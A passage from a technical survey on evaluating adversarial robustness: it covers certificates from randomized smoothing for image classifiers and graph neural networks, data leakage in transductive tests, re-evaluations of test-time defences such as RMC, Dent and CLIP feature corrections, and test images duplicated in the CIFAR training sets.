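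Suppose a model has 70% certified accuracy on new images at some radius, but it has memorised 400 of the 1,000 test images with their labels and gets all of those right at that radius. Its score is (400 + 0.7 × 600) / 1,000, or 82%. This 12-point bias is much larger than the sampling error for 1,000 independent images, which would be about 1.4 points. A larger test set with the same proportion of memorised images would not reduce the bias, and neither would more noisy copies per image, which only make each certificate more precise.

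### Random deletion in a graph

Edges are either present or absent, so smoothing for graphs uses random deletion, sometimes combined with random addition. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.6, and an attacker adds one false citation to paper T from the five-paper graph. The false citation is missing from 60% of the random copies, and the attack doesn't change the classifier's votes on those. In the worst case, its votes on the other 40% are all for the wrong subject.

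If databases had 85% of the vote before the attack and robotics 15%, databases keeps at least 0.6 × 85%, or 51%, and robotics gets at most 0.6 × 15% + 40%, or 49%. The prediction is therefore certified against one false citation. With two false citations, only 36% of the copies lack both, so even a unanimous vote before the attack isn't enough to certify the prediction.

So the ceiling here depends on the noise as well as the number of copies. A GNN that recalls T can make the vote unanimous, so leakage can bring more papers up to the ceiling, but it can't extend the certificate to two false citations.

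### Intercepting messages

In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who controls a few nodes and can rewrite all their features after training, but can't change any edges. A GNN passes information along edges, so the rewritten features influence a prediction only if they reach the target node. The noise can block them by deleting each edge with probability $p_d$ and masking each node with probability $p_a$. Masking replaces a node's features with a fixed set of numbers that the model learns in training.

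Let $\Delta$ be the highest probability, over all choices of attacked nodes, that at least one message from them reaches the target. An attack can lower the winning class's share of the vote by at most $\Delta$ and raise another's by at most $\Delta$. The prediction is therefore safe if

$$p_{\text{first}}-\Delta\ >\ p_{\text{second}}+\Delta$$

where the two shares are those of the most frequent and second most frequent class on the clean graph. In practice, the method estimates both from random copies and uses cautious bounds, as for images.

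Suppose a two-layer GNN classifies the five papers, and the attacker rewrites the text of A. A's message can reach T directly or through B. With $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$, values from one of the paper's main experiments, the direct route stays intact with probability 0.69, and the route through B with probability 0.69², or 0.476. At least one route is intact with probability 0.838. A must also be unmasked, which has probability 0.206, so its message reaches T with probability about 0.173. The lead in the vote must exceed twice this, or 34.5 percentage points, so a vote of 70% to 30% is enough. If the attacker rewrites both A and B, the method's bound on $\Delta$ rises to 0.315, and the required lead to 63 points.

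The guarantees are stronger against attacks further away, because messages from distant papers have more edges to cross. They are also stronger in sparse graphs, which have fewer routes. Counting these routes requires knowing the edges, which is why the paper calls the certificate "gray-box".

No certificate is possible once $\Delta$ reaches one half. If the noise only masks nodes, $\Delta$ is $1-p_a^{\rho}$ for $\rho$ attacked nodes. At $p_a=0.85$ this gives 0.478 for four nodes and 0.556 for five, so at most four nodes can be certified. Certifying four requires a lead of 95.6 points, so a small increase in agreement from memorisation could matter a great deal near this limit.

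#### The objection to transductive evaluation

The method also works in the transductive setting, but Scholten and colleagues object to evaluating certificates transductively under evasion attacks because there is no separate test data. In their example, someone trains a GNN, collects its predictions for every paper in the graph and overfits a text-only MLP to them. The MLP will be about as accurate as the GNN on those papers, and messages from other papers cannot change its predictions. The GPRGNN of Gosch and colleagues later reached almost the same solution through adversarial training.

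For their main experiments, Scholten and colleagues split the data inductively, as Gosch and colleagues do, and add the validation and test nodes only after training. They also delete edges and mask nodes during training so that the GNN learns to handle incomplete graphs. The certificates use 1,000 random copies to find the winning class and 3,000 to bound the shares, with an error level of 1%. In the setting from the example above, a GAT reached 79% clean accuracy on Cora-ML.

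An appendix also gives transductive results for a smoothed GAT on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, beside inductive results for the same design. Both appear as curves that plot certified robustness against accuracy, and the authors do not quantify the difference. A gap between the curves would be hard to interpret in any case:

- The transductive experiments leave out an optional component, the skip-connection, which gives the model the target paper's own unmasked text in every random copy. Without it, masking hides this text in a share $p_a$ of the copies, so a model that recognises papers by their text can't recall them there. The design is therefore less prone to this kind of leakage than the MLP in the objection.
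- The curves show the best results from 1,000 runs with randomly drawn noise levels. Accuracy and robustness are both measured on test papers, so the choice of runs makes the curves somewhat optimistic in either setting.
- The main robustness measure is the certified ratio, which also counts wrong predictions if they are stable. A model that always answers "databases" has a perfect certified ratio.

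The transductive setting alone doesn't ensure a high score. In that setting, the paper's smoothed GCN reached only 53% clean accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, the large citation graph that Gosch and colleagues also used. Leakage also has little bearing on computing time, which the paper compares on Cora-ML. Its certificates needed 2,000 random copies and 17 seconds, while an earlier method by Bojchevski and colleagues (2020) used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. Scholten and colleagues adopted the earlier method's transductive setting to make this comparison fair.

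### Certified accuracy without test papers in training

Gosch and colleagues certified their inductively trained models with the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. They used 100,000 random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.01, and set the error level at 5%. The table shows results for CiteSeer. "Adversarial" means self-training combined with adversarial training against PR-BCD, and Soft Median is a defence that reduces the influence of unusual neighbours.

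| Model | Accuracy after smoothing | Certified accuracy, 3 edges added | Certified accuracy, 5 edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, normal | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GCN, adversarial | 42.5% | 11.8% | 16.2% |
| Soft Median | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, normal | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN's certified accuracy was only half a point below its ordinary accuracy, although its training graph contained no test papers. A gap this small is therefore not proof of leakage.

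It may instead reflect how little the model depends on edges. CiteSeer has about 2,100 to 3,300 papers, depending on the version, so an addition probability of 0.01 gives each paper 20 to 30 random links, while the deletions typically leave only one or two of its genuine links. Smoothing therefore reduced the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%, but the GPRGNN's only from 72.6% to 71.2%. The GPRGNN had learned to rely heavily on a paper's own text, which this noise doesn't change.

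A transductively trained GPRGNN that ignores edges would presumably also get a flat certified score, but part of its accuracy would come from pseudo-labels for the test papers. Its certificates would be as valid as those of an inductively trained model, although only the inductive score estimates performance on new papers.

### A certificate against injected nodes

The injection attacks of the previous section add fake nodes instead of rewriting existing ones. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, certify predictions against up to $\rho$ fake nodes with arbitrary features, each with at most $\tau$ edges. Their noise deletes edges with probability $p_e$ and cuts off nodes, with all their edges, with probability $p_n$. A fake node is harmless in a random copy if none of its edges survive. This happens to all the fake nodes at once with probability

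$$\tilde p=\left(p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\right)^{\rho}$$

The first term covers the case where the noise cuts off the fake node. Otherwise, each of the fake node's edges must disappear, either directly or because the noise cuts off the genuine node at the other end. As in the example with T, the prediction is certified if $\tilde p\,(p_{\text{first}}-p_{\text{second}}+1)>1$.

Suppose an attacker adds ten fake papers with five edges each. If the noise only deletes edges, each with probability 0.9, all 50 false edges disappear in 0.5% of the copies, and no certificate is possible. If the noise also cuts off each node with probability 0.9, $\tilde p$ rises to 0.952, and a lead of just over 5 points is enough for a certificate. On Cora-ML, certified accuracy against this attack was 72.9%, compared with zero when the noise only deleted edges.

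At these deletion rates, however, the GNN can rarely use the graph. A paper with an average number of citations has no links in about 99.4% of the copies. Its features remain, so the smoothed model classifies it almost entirely from its text. Clean accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 80.9% for the version that only deletes edges.

The certificates were also close to the maximum possible. Lai and colleagues report an average certified radius of 100.6 fake nodes on Cora-ML, counting misclassified papers as zero, or about 137 when averaged over only the correctly classified papers. Such a high average implies that both probabilities were 0.9, and at those values the formula allows at most 141. In the image example, a result this close to the maximum was a sign of recall, but here it has a simpler explanation. If the GNN receives the same isolated text in nearly all the copies, the votes will agree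 whether or not it has memorised anything.

#### Does the objection apply?

Lai and colleagues do not say whether their evasion experiments are transductive, but the procedure is, because it trains the GCN on noisy copies of the clean graph $G$ and then certifies nodes of the same $G$. On Cora-ML, they use 50 labelled papers per class for training, 50 per class for validation, and the remaining 77% of the graph's papers for testing.

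The objection therefore applies. The list of genuine papers from the previous section would even come with a certificate. Its protection doesn't depend on the number of fake nodes, so its certified radius is infinite, which no smoothing method can beat on the same test.

Lai and colleagues exclude one trivial solution, an MLP, which is immune to injection after training. They report only noise levels at which the smoothed GCN is more accurate than an MLP. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't address Scholten and colleagues' objection, because their MLP learns a GNN's predictions for the test papers and would be more accurate than one trained only on true labels.

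There is little reason to think the reported GCN memorised its test papers, because its training uses no pseudo-labels and the noise usually separates the labelled papers from all others. The GCN's 73.5% may therefore be close to what it would achieve on new papers of the same kind, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The same work also covers poisoning, where the procedure trains a separate GCN on each of 1,000 random copies and takes a vote. The objection doesn't apply here because the defender never has a clean graph to store. A version in which models abstain on isolated papers certified 55.4% of test papers on Cora-ML and 42.8% on CiteSeer against ten fake papers with five edges each.

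### Certifying many nodes at once

Certifying nodes one at a time assumes the attacker can design a different graph for each target, but a real attacker has to choose a single set of fake nodes and divide their edges among all the targets. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this restriction to certify many nodes together. Its threat model covers only evasion, and the noise is the same as in the 2023 method.

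The certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of target nodes keep their predictions, whichever permitted graph the attacker chooses, but it does not identify those nodes. To find this number, the method treats a node as lost once the probability that it receives a message from a fake node reaches half the lead in its vote. It then looks for the division of false edges that loses the most nodes. The exact problem is too hard to solve at realistic sizes, so the method allows fractions of edges and nodes. This can only increase the estimated damage, so the guarantee remains valid.

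A rough calculation shows why this helps. With $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, a message along one false edge arrives with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the vote is unanimous, the attacker needs about 35 direct links per target to raise the chance that at least one message arrives to 50%. On CiteSeer, 140 fake papers with four edges each provide 560 links, enough for 16 targets. Indirect routes and the fractional solution add a few more targets. The published certified rate is 81.2%, so about 19 of 100 targets are lost.

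| Fake papers on CiteSeer, four edges each | 20 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node at a time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |

The first row falls from 100% to zero because all the certificates reach the same maximum, calculated from the formula as 44 fake papers for these values.

These percentages cover only test papers that the model already classifies correctly, from which the 100 targets are drawn at random, so they are not certified accuracies. If the model classified 70% of all test papers correctly, 81.2% would correspond to a certified accuracy of about 57%. This selection also hides some of the possible effect of leakage, because the percentage would reflect larger leads in the vote but not extra correct predictions from recall.

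The theorem assumes a GNN trained on $G$ and a test node in $G$, and the test papers are those left after choosing the training and validation sets. The setting is again transductive, so a list of genuine nodes would score 100% in every column. Both rows use the same smoothed model, so comparing them is less vulnerable to this problem. Memorisation by the model can't explain the gain, which comes from the more realistic attacker.

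More recent certificates still need to be tested on unseen inputs. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides a graph into subgraphs so that each change affects only a limited number of them, then classifies each subgraph with a GNN and takes a vote. Its guarantee has no sampling error and covers changes to edges, nodes and features together. But the size of the guarantee depends on the winning class's lead in the vote, which can be larger for nodes that the GNN saw in training. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* uses a transductive setup and relies on smoothing.

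### Different noise for each image

Some image certificates use the test input to set the noise level $\sigma$. A single $\sigma$ for all images is a compromise, because more noise raises the maximum possible radius but makes images harder to classify. *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra et al., 2020) sets $\sigma$ separately for each test image to make its certified radius as large as possible. *ANCER* (Eiras et al., 2021) also varies the noise between directions, so that the certified region can be longer in some directions than in others.

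The usual proof fails when $\sigma$ depends on the input, because it compares the votes at $x$ with those at a nearby image $x'$ and assumes the same noise at both. Suppose the method picks $\sigma=0.5$ for $x$, predicts "dog" and calculates a radius of 1.0. An attacker then submits an image 0.3 away, for which the method picks $\sigma=0.25$ and predicts "cat". The radius is correct for a classifier that always uses $\sigma=0.5$, but this method used a different $\sigma$ for the second image.

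Súkeník and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), show that such certificates lack a formal guarantee. They also prove that $\sigma$ must change very slowly from one image to the next for a proof to be possible, especially for images with many pixels. This is because even a small change in $\sigma$ changes the length of the noise noticeably. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and noise with $\sigma=0.5$ almost always has a total length close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At $\sigma=0.55$ the typical length is 30.5. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, even around the same image, so the votes on one set provide almost no information about the votes on the other.

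#### Repairing the guarantee with a memory

Alfarra and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues restore consistency by storing each image that arrives, together with its predicted class and certified region. The next image then falls into one of three cases:

- If it lies inside a stored region, it receives the stored class, and its own certified region must fit inside the stored one.
- If it lies outside but its region overlaps one with a different class, the method shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.
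- Otherwise, it keeps its own prediction and region.

As a result, certified regions with different classes never overlap. In the example, $x$ arrives first, and every input within 1.0 of it gets the label "dog", including the attacked image.

This memory differs from leakage in training. It starts empty and fills only after training, with images that a deployed system would also receive. It contains the model's predictions and no true labels, so a misclassified image passes its wrong class to its neighbours. The base classifier $f$ doesn't change, and the method receives no information about clean images before they arrive.

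This still resembles the memory wrapper from the proof section. If a test processes the clean image first, the wrapper can undo a later attack on that image by returning its earlier prediction. But a real attacker may submit an altered image to a system that has never received the original.

Suppose the attacked image arrives first, and the method predicts "cat" with a certified radius of, say, 0.4. The clean image $x$ is 0.3 away, so the method also labels it "cat" when it arrives. The two predictions agree in either order, but both are wrong when the attacked image arrives first and correct when the clean image does.

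The guarantee is therefore weaker than that of ordinary smoothing. With a fixed $\sigma$, a radius of 1.0 means that the prediction would have been the same if an attacker had replaced $x$ with any image within that distance. With the memory, it means only that such images will receive the same prediction if they arrive after $x$. In most evasion attacks, the attacker alters the image before the classifier receives it, and only the fixed-$\sigma$ guarantee covers that case.

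An attacker who can submit many images could also exploit the order by getting regions assigned to the wrong class before the test images arrive. Certified accuracy would then depend on the attacker's earlier submissions as well as on the test set. Evaluators could measure part of this effect by repeating the test in several random orders. A stricter test would start with an empty memory for each image and submit the attacked version first, which removes the protection the memory offers.

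## Defences that adapt to the test inputs they receive

Some defences adjust to the test inputs after they arrive. They may retrain part of an image classifier on the new images, or correct the features it has computed from an image before it predicts a class. Such defences use unlabelled test data, as the leaked graph tests did, but the attacker has already changed the inputs when the defender receives them. The defender has no clean copy to store, and so can't undo an attack by recalling the original.

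Research on these defences also uses the word "transductive", but to mean access to attacked test inputs rather than clean ones. This access is not data leakage if the defender would have it in practice. For example, a website that checks each day's uploads at night has the whole batch, including the attackers' images, before it makes any decision. A fair test must therefore attack the images before the model adapts to them. If a researcher lets the model adapt to the clean test images and attacks them afterwards, there is data leakage again.

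### What a batch of attacked inputs reveals

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, prove that access to the attacked inputs can help. In their setting, the attacker may move each test input by up to a distance $\gamma$ and knows all the data and the learning algorithm. The learner then receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ attacked test inputs, and has to label the latter. It chooses a classifier that meets two conditions:

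- It labels every training input correctly and gives the same label to all points within $\gamma$ of it.
- Around each test input received, it also gives the same label to all points within $\gamma$, whichever label that is.

Suppose each image is a single number, with cats at the low end and dogs at the high end, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The training set has a cat at 0.20 and a dog at 0.90, so the boundary could be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.80. The attacked test images arrive at 0.30, 0.42, 0.63 and 0.75. The boundary must also be at least 0.1 away from each of these, which leaves only the values between 0.52 and 0.53. The test images narrow down the boundary even though they are unlabelled and the attacker has moved them.

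The proof has three steps:

1. The original of each attacked input lies within $\gamma$ of it, so the chosen classifier gives both the same label. Every error on an attacked input is therefore also an error on its original.
2. The training and test originals come from the same source, so they are like $2n$ examples split at random into two halves. If a classifier makes $k$ errors on them, the probability that all $k$ fall into the test half is at most $2^{-k}$.
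3. The classifiers under consideration can label $2n$ examples in at most about $(2n)^d$ ways. Adding up the probabilities over all of these gives the bound.

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong is at most

$$\frac{d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

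For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=1\%$, this is 1.5%. The guarantee holds for every permitted attack on the test inputs, even if the attacker has also moved the training inputs by up to $\gamma$.

However, the bound relies on the strong assumption that some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors even when the attacker can move inputs by $2\gamma$. If the best classifier has an error rate of $e$ at that larger distance, the bound becomes $2e$ plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. An error rate of $e=45\%$ would not be surprising for today's image attacks, and it would make the bound at least 90%, which is almost uninformative. Neural networks also tend to have VC dimensions too large for the formula to be useful.

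In the inductive setting, the best earlier guarantee needed a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$, but it compared the learner with the best classifier at $\gamma$ rather than $2\gamma$. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the transductive problem is easier. Montasser and colleagues suggest that it might be easier because an inductive attacker can concentrate on the one input that counts, whereas a transductive attacker must commit to changes for the whole batch, and the learner can use all of them.

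In ordinary learning this difference disappears, because the learner can set aside half the training examples and use them in place of the test batch. That doesn't work when the test inputs are attacked, because the substitute examples would have to include the attacker's changes, which the learner doesn't have.

### Permission to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the limit on distance, so the attacker can submit anything. An attacker who finds a single image that the classifier gets wrong can then fill the batch with copies of it, and a classifier that must answer every time will be wrong every time. Their learner may therefore abstain. The order of events is as follows:

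1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier $h$.
2. The attacker, who knows $h$, replaces any number of the genuine test inputs.
3. The learner examines the batch and decides which inputs to reject.

For the third step, the Rejectron algorithm looks for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on all training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch.

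This limits the errors because the correct classifier is a candidate in the search. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the correct classifier would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would continue. Rejectron rejects few genuine inputs because it never rejects a training example, and genuine test inputs come from the same source.

The argument assumes that the correct classifier is of the type being considered and stays the same between training and test. The values from the previous example guarantee that at most 17% of the batch are errors and that Rejectron would reject at most 17% of the original, genuine inputs. Lowering both bounds to 1.5% would take about 2 million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some types of classifier, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

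These figures are not comparable with robust accuracy, because the learner is not penalised for rejecting an attacked input. If the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, Rejectron can reject all of those inputs and a further 17% and still meet the guarantee. Every rejected input would count as a failure under robust accuracy.

An experiment with neural networks shows that the defence depends heavily on its assumptions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested URejectron, a variant that does not use the training labels, on photographs of traffic signs. It worked as intended against a standard PGD attack, but it failed to reject images from a different attack, which caused many errors. It also rejected all the images in a test with harmless changes such as slightly increased brightness.

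### Who moves last

A defence that adapts at test time moves after the attacker, who would have the last move against a fixed model. The following invented accuracies for two models under two attacks show why this order matters.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% |

If the defender has to commit to one model, the attacker picks the attack that works against it, and accuracy is 40%. If the defender can choose after receiving the attacked images and can tell which attack produced them, accuracy is 80%. In general, if $L(F,\tilde U)$ is the error of model $F$ on the attacked batch $\tilde U$, then

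$$\max_{\tilde U}\ \min_F\ L(F,\tilde U)\ \le\ \min_F\ \max_{\tilde U}\ L(F,\tilde U)$$

The left-hand side is the error when the defender moves last and chooses perfectly. It is never larger than the right-hand side, which is the error when the attacker moves last.

But a real defender has no test labels, so it can't choose perfectly. It follows a rule $\Gamma$ that turns the attacked batch into a model, and moving last helps it little if the attacker knows the rule and can plan for it. Suppose the defender recognises attack P by a visible trace. The attacker can add this trace to attack Q, so that the defender switches to Model 2 and accuracy returns to 40%.

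The defender can make the move less predictable with random choices that the attacker doesn't know. Choosing between the two models by coin toss after the attack arrives gives 60% on average, whatever the attack.

The attacker therefore has to maximise $L(\Gamma(\tilde U),\tilde U)$, which is difficult because each change to the images also changes the model that will classify them. It is easier to attack the model as it was before adapting and then let the defence adapt. This attack gives the 80% in the example, because the attacker does not plan for how the defence will adapt.

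### Two early defences and their re-evaluation

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), from 2020, adapts the network to one test image at a time. It finds the images most similar to the test image in a training set that includes attacked images, briefly retrains the network on them and classifies the test image. The network keeps these changes when it moves to the next image. Defensive entropy minimisation (Dent), from 2021, starts from the original network each time and adjusts only some scaling parameters. It makes predictions on the incoming images more confident while discouraging predictions that assign them all to the same class.

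Chen, Wu and colleagues tested both defences against attackers who know the defence but not its random choices. Their first attack alternates between attacking the current model and running the defence on the resulting images to get a new model. This often fails, because images that defeat one model may not defeat the next. Their second attack, Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), looks for images that defeat all the models from earlier rounds at once, since such images are more likely to defeat the next model too.

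The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks on fixed models. In the middle column, it attacks the base model, and the defence then adapts to the resulting images.

| Defence | Base model alone, AutoAttack | With defence, AutoAttack on base model | With defence, most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
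| RMC, adversarially trained base model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| Dent, adversarially trained base model | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Retraining for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC appeared to make an ordinary network almost immune to attack, but the network's accuracy was only 8% when the attacker planned for the defence. Adding RMC to an adversarially trained network made the network less robust. These tests favoured the defender, since the attacker had no access to the model that RMC carried over from image to image.

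For Dent, the table shows one of seven base models. Dent's original evaluation applied AutoAttack directly to the adapting network, which gave 80.1% for this model, 23 points more than without Dent. A simpler attack on the fixed network, designed to produce confident wrong predictions, removed nearly all of this gain. Dent makes predictions more confident, so it probably has little effect on images that the network already misclassifies with high confidence. Under this attack, adding Dent changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.4 points across the seven base models. Each test used 1,000 images, so most of these differences are within or close to the sampling error.

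The order in which images arrive also matters, as it did for the certificates with a memory. An attacker could collect many images and then submit them in the most harmful order. The main experiments did not allow this, but Dent failed completely in a separate test that allowed it.

The domain-adversarial network was the researchers' own experiment. This defence trains a new network on labelled training images and unlabelled attacked ones, and encourages it to represent both in the same way. The alternating attack left it with 54.0% accuracy, which might have been mistaken for real robustness, but GMSA left it with 5.5%.

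Retraining for each batch was the only method with a clear advantage. The defender waits for the attacked images and then adversarially trains a new network with fresh random choices. The attacker prepared images by attacking ten such networks at once, but these transferred poorly to the defender's new network. Robust accuracy was 9 points higher than for a fixed network on CIFAR-10 and 8 points higher on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

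The gain may have little to do with learning from the test images, because a new network that the attacker has never had access to is already harder to attack. A comparison with a network that the defender retrains just as late, but without the test images, would help test this. Training a network for every batch also takes a lot of computation, and the advantage would shrink if the attacker could obtain the new network before submitting more images.

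In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a broader selection of image defences. None was significantly better than a fixed model under careful testing, and some made the underlying model less robust while increasing computing time. The researchers still consider the approach promising and recommend ways to test it.

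### Credit for images that were already wrong

Many recent test-time defences protect CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, called features, and picks the description whose features are closest to those of the image. Several of these defences leave the model unchanged and correct only the image's features. They add random noise to the image, average the features of the noisy copies, and move the original features towards this average or beyond it:

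$$f_{\text{corrected}}=f+\alpha\,(f_{\text{average}}-f)$$

Here $f$ denotes the features of the image received. With $\alpha=1$ the corrected features equal the average, and with a larger $\alpha$ they overshoot it. The correction is meant to push the features back after the attack has pushed them away from the correct class.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found an error in how researchers score such defences. Undefended CLIP classifies an average of 66.5% of clean images correctly across 12 datasets, but the usual protocol also attacks the images it gets wrong. The attack uses the true label to move an image's features away from the correct class. When the defence reverses this movement and overshoots, the features can end up in the correct class. The protocol then counts the image as successfully defended, even though CLIP had misclassified it before the attack.

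Suppose CLIP classifies 665 of 1,000 images correctly. After an attack, the defence restores the correct prediction for 450 of these and also corrects 200 of the 335 that CLIP had misclassified. Under the usual protocol, robust accuracy is 65%, but 20 of those percentage points come from images that an attacker would not have needed to alter.

Malik and colleagues call this "label leakage", because the attack passes information about the true label to the defence. They measured it for Defend-CLIP, a 2026 defence, at its published settings. The attack radius is the largest permitted change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

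| Attack radius | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation at published settings, percentage points | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Highest score found by varying the settings | 73.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 85.3% |

At the published settings, the error is modest. With stronger corrections, the usual protocol gives scores far above CLIP's clean accuracy, and the highest score occurs under the strongest attack. At its peak, the correction led to correct predictions on about two-thirds of the originally misclassified images. Anyone who tuned $\alpha$ with this protocol would always have picked the largest value tested, so the error can also affect the choice of defence.

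In a control experiment, the researchers applied the same correction to the misclassified images without attacking them first, and almost none were then classified correctly. The correct predictions in the main test therefore depended on information that the attack had added.

The corrected protocol attacks only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, and passes the rest through the defence unchanged. No setting scored above 66.5% under this protocol.

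The same error may have affected the early tests of RMC. In experiments by Chen, Wu and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.3% clean accuracy, but with RMC it reached 97.6% under a PGD attack on the base model. If both figures refer to the same 1,000 images, the network misclassified at least 3.3% of them before the attack but classified them correctly with RMC after it. RMC doesn't use the correction formula above, but it compares incoming images with attacked training images, so the attacker's changes could have revealed the class.

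### What the corrected protocol still misses

Malik and colleagues also used the corrected protocol to re-evaluate six CLIP defences from 2025 and 2026 and to test their own, ReACT-CLIP. ReACT-CLIP adds weak and strong noise to each image, compares how far the features move, and uses the difference to set the strength of the correction. It does not change the image if a combined score suggests that the image has not been attacked. The table gives accuracy under PGD, averaged over the 12 datasets.

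| Defence | Clean | Radius 1 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| DOC | 62.9% | 43.7% | 32.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| SS-TPT | 63.3% | 55.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
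| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

Some of these figures can't be worst-case accuracies. AOM is 5.3 points more accurate under the weakest attack than on clean images. An attacker could leave the images unchanged, so AOM's worst-case accuracy at any radius is at most its clean accuracy, 50.6%. In both tests, the corrected protocol doesn't alter the images that undefended CLIP misclassifies, so the difference must come from images that CLIP classifies correctly. AOM corrects every image, which makes it misclassify many clean ones, but under attack the correction has a perturbation to reverse.

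ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rises from 58.5% at radius 1 to 61.0% at radius 4. An attacker who may change pixels by 4 may also change them by only 1, so the worst-case accuracy at the larger radii can't be above 58.5%. MAC's accuracy rises even more with the radius. The corrected protocol keeps scores below the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP, but it does not guarantee that they fall as the radius grows. Evaluators could fix this with little extra work by counting an image as robust only if the defence classifies it correctly without an attack and under every attack up to the stated radius.

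Tuning and testing also overlap slightly in ReACT-CLIP. Malik and colleagues set the strength of its correction using attacked images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, and justify the intervention threshold with results on the test datasets. This probably made little difference. The calibration fits only two numbers, and accuracy was between 59% and 64% in a PGD test with more steps on nine datasets that did not include Caltech256.

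A larger uncertainty is that all the attacks in this comparison target undefended CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because an attacker can download CLIP but may not know what a particular user has added to it. Earlier work on these defences tests them the same way, but this kind of test greatly overstated RMC's robustness.

ReACT-CLIP's roughly constant 60% therefore estimates its performance against attackers who don't know about the defence. Its correction is smooth apart from the on-off decision, so an attacker who knew about the defence could search for images that remain misclassified after the correction, or that score too low to trigger it.

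## Test data in the training sets of robust image classifiers and language models

Most robust image classifiers do not change at test time, and their training images are meant to differ from the test images. Test images can still influence a classifier if its training data contain copies of them, or if researchers use test results to choose between versions of the model.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

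Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for copies in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures gathered automatically through image search engines. The same photograph can appear on several websites in slightly different versions, so one version can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

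Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to compare images. These features change little when an image is shifted, stretched or recoloured, so they can reveal edited copies that a pixel comparison would miss. For each test image, they found the training image with the most similar features. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 in a row showed clearly different pictures. A pair counted as a duplicate if both images came from the same camera shot, or if the difference was noticeable only at a second glance.

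Barz and Denzler found 286 duplicates between the test and training images of CIFAR-10, and 891 for CIFAR-100. A ResNet-110 network misclassified none of the duplicated test images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. They then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and tested six networks again. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

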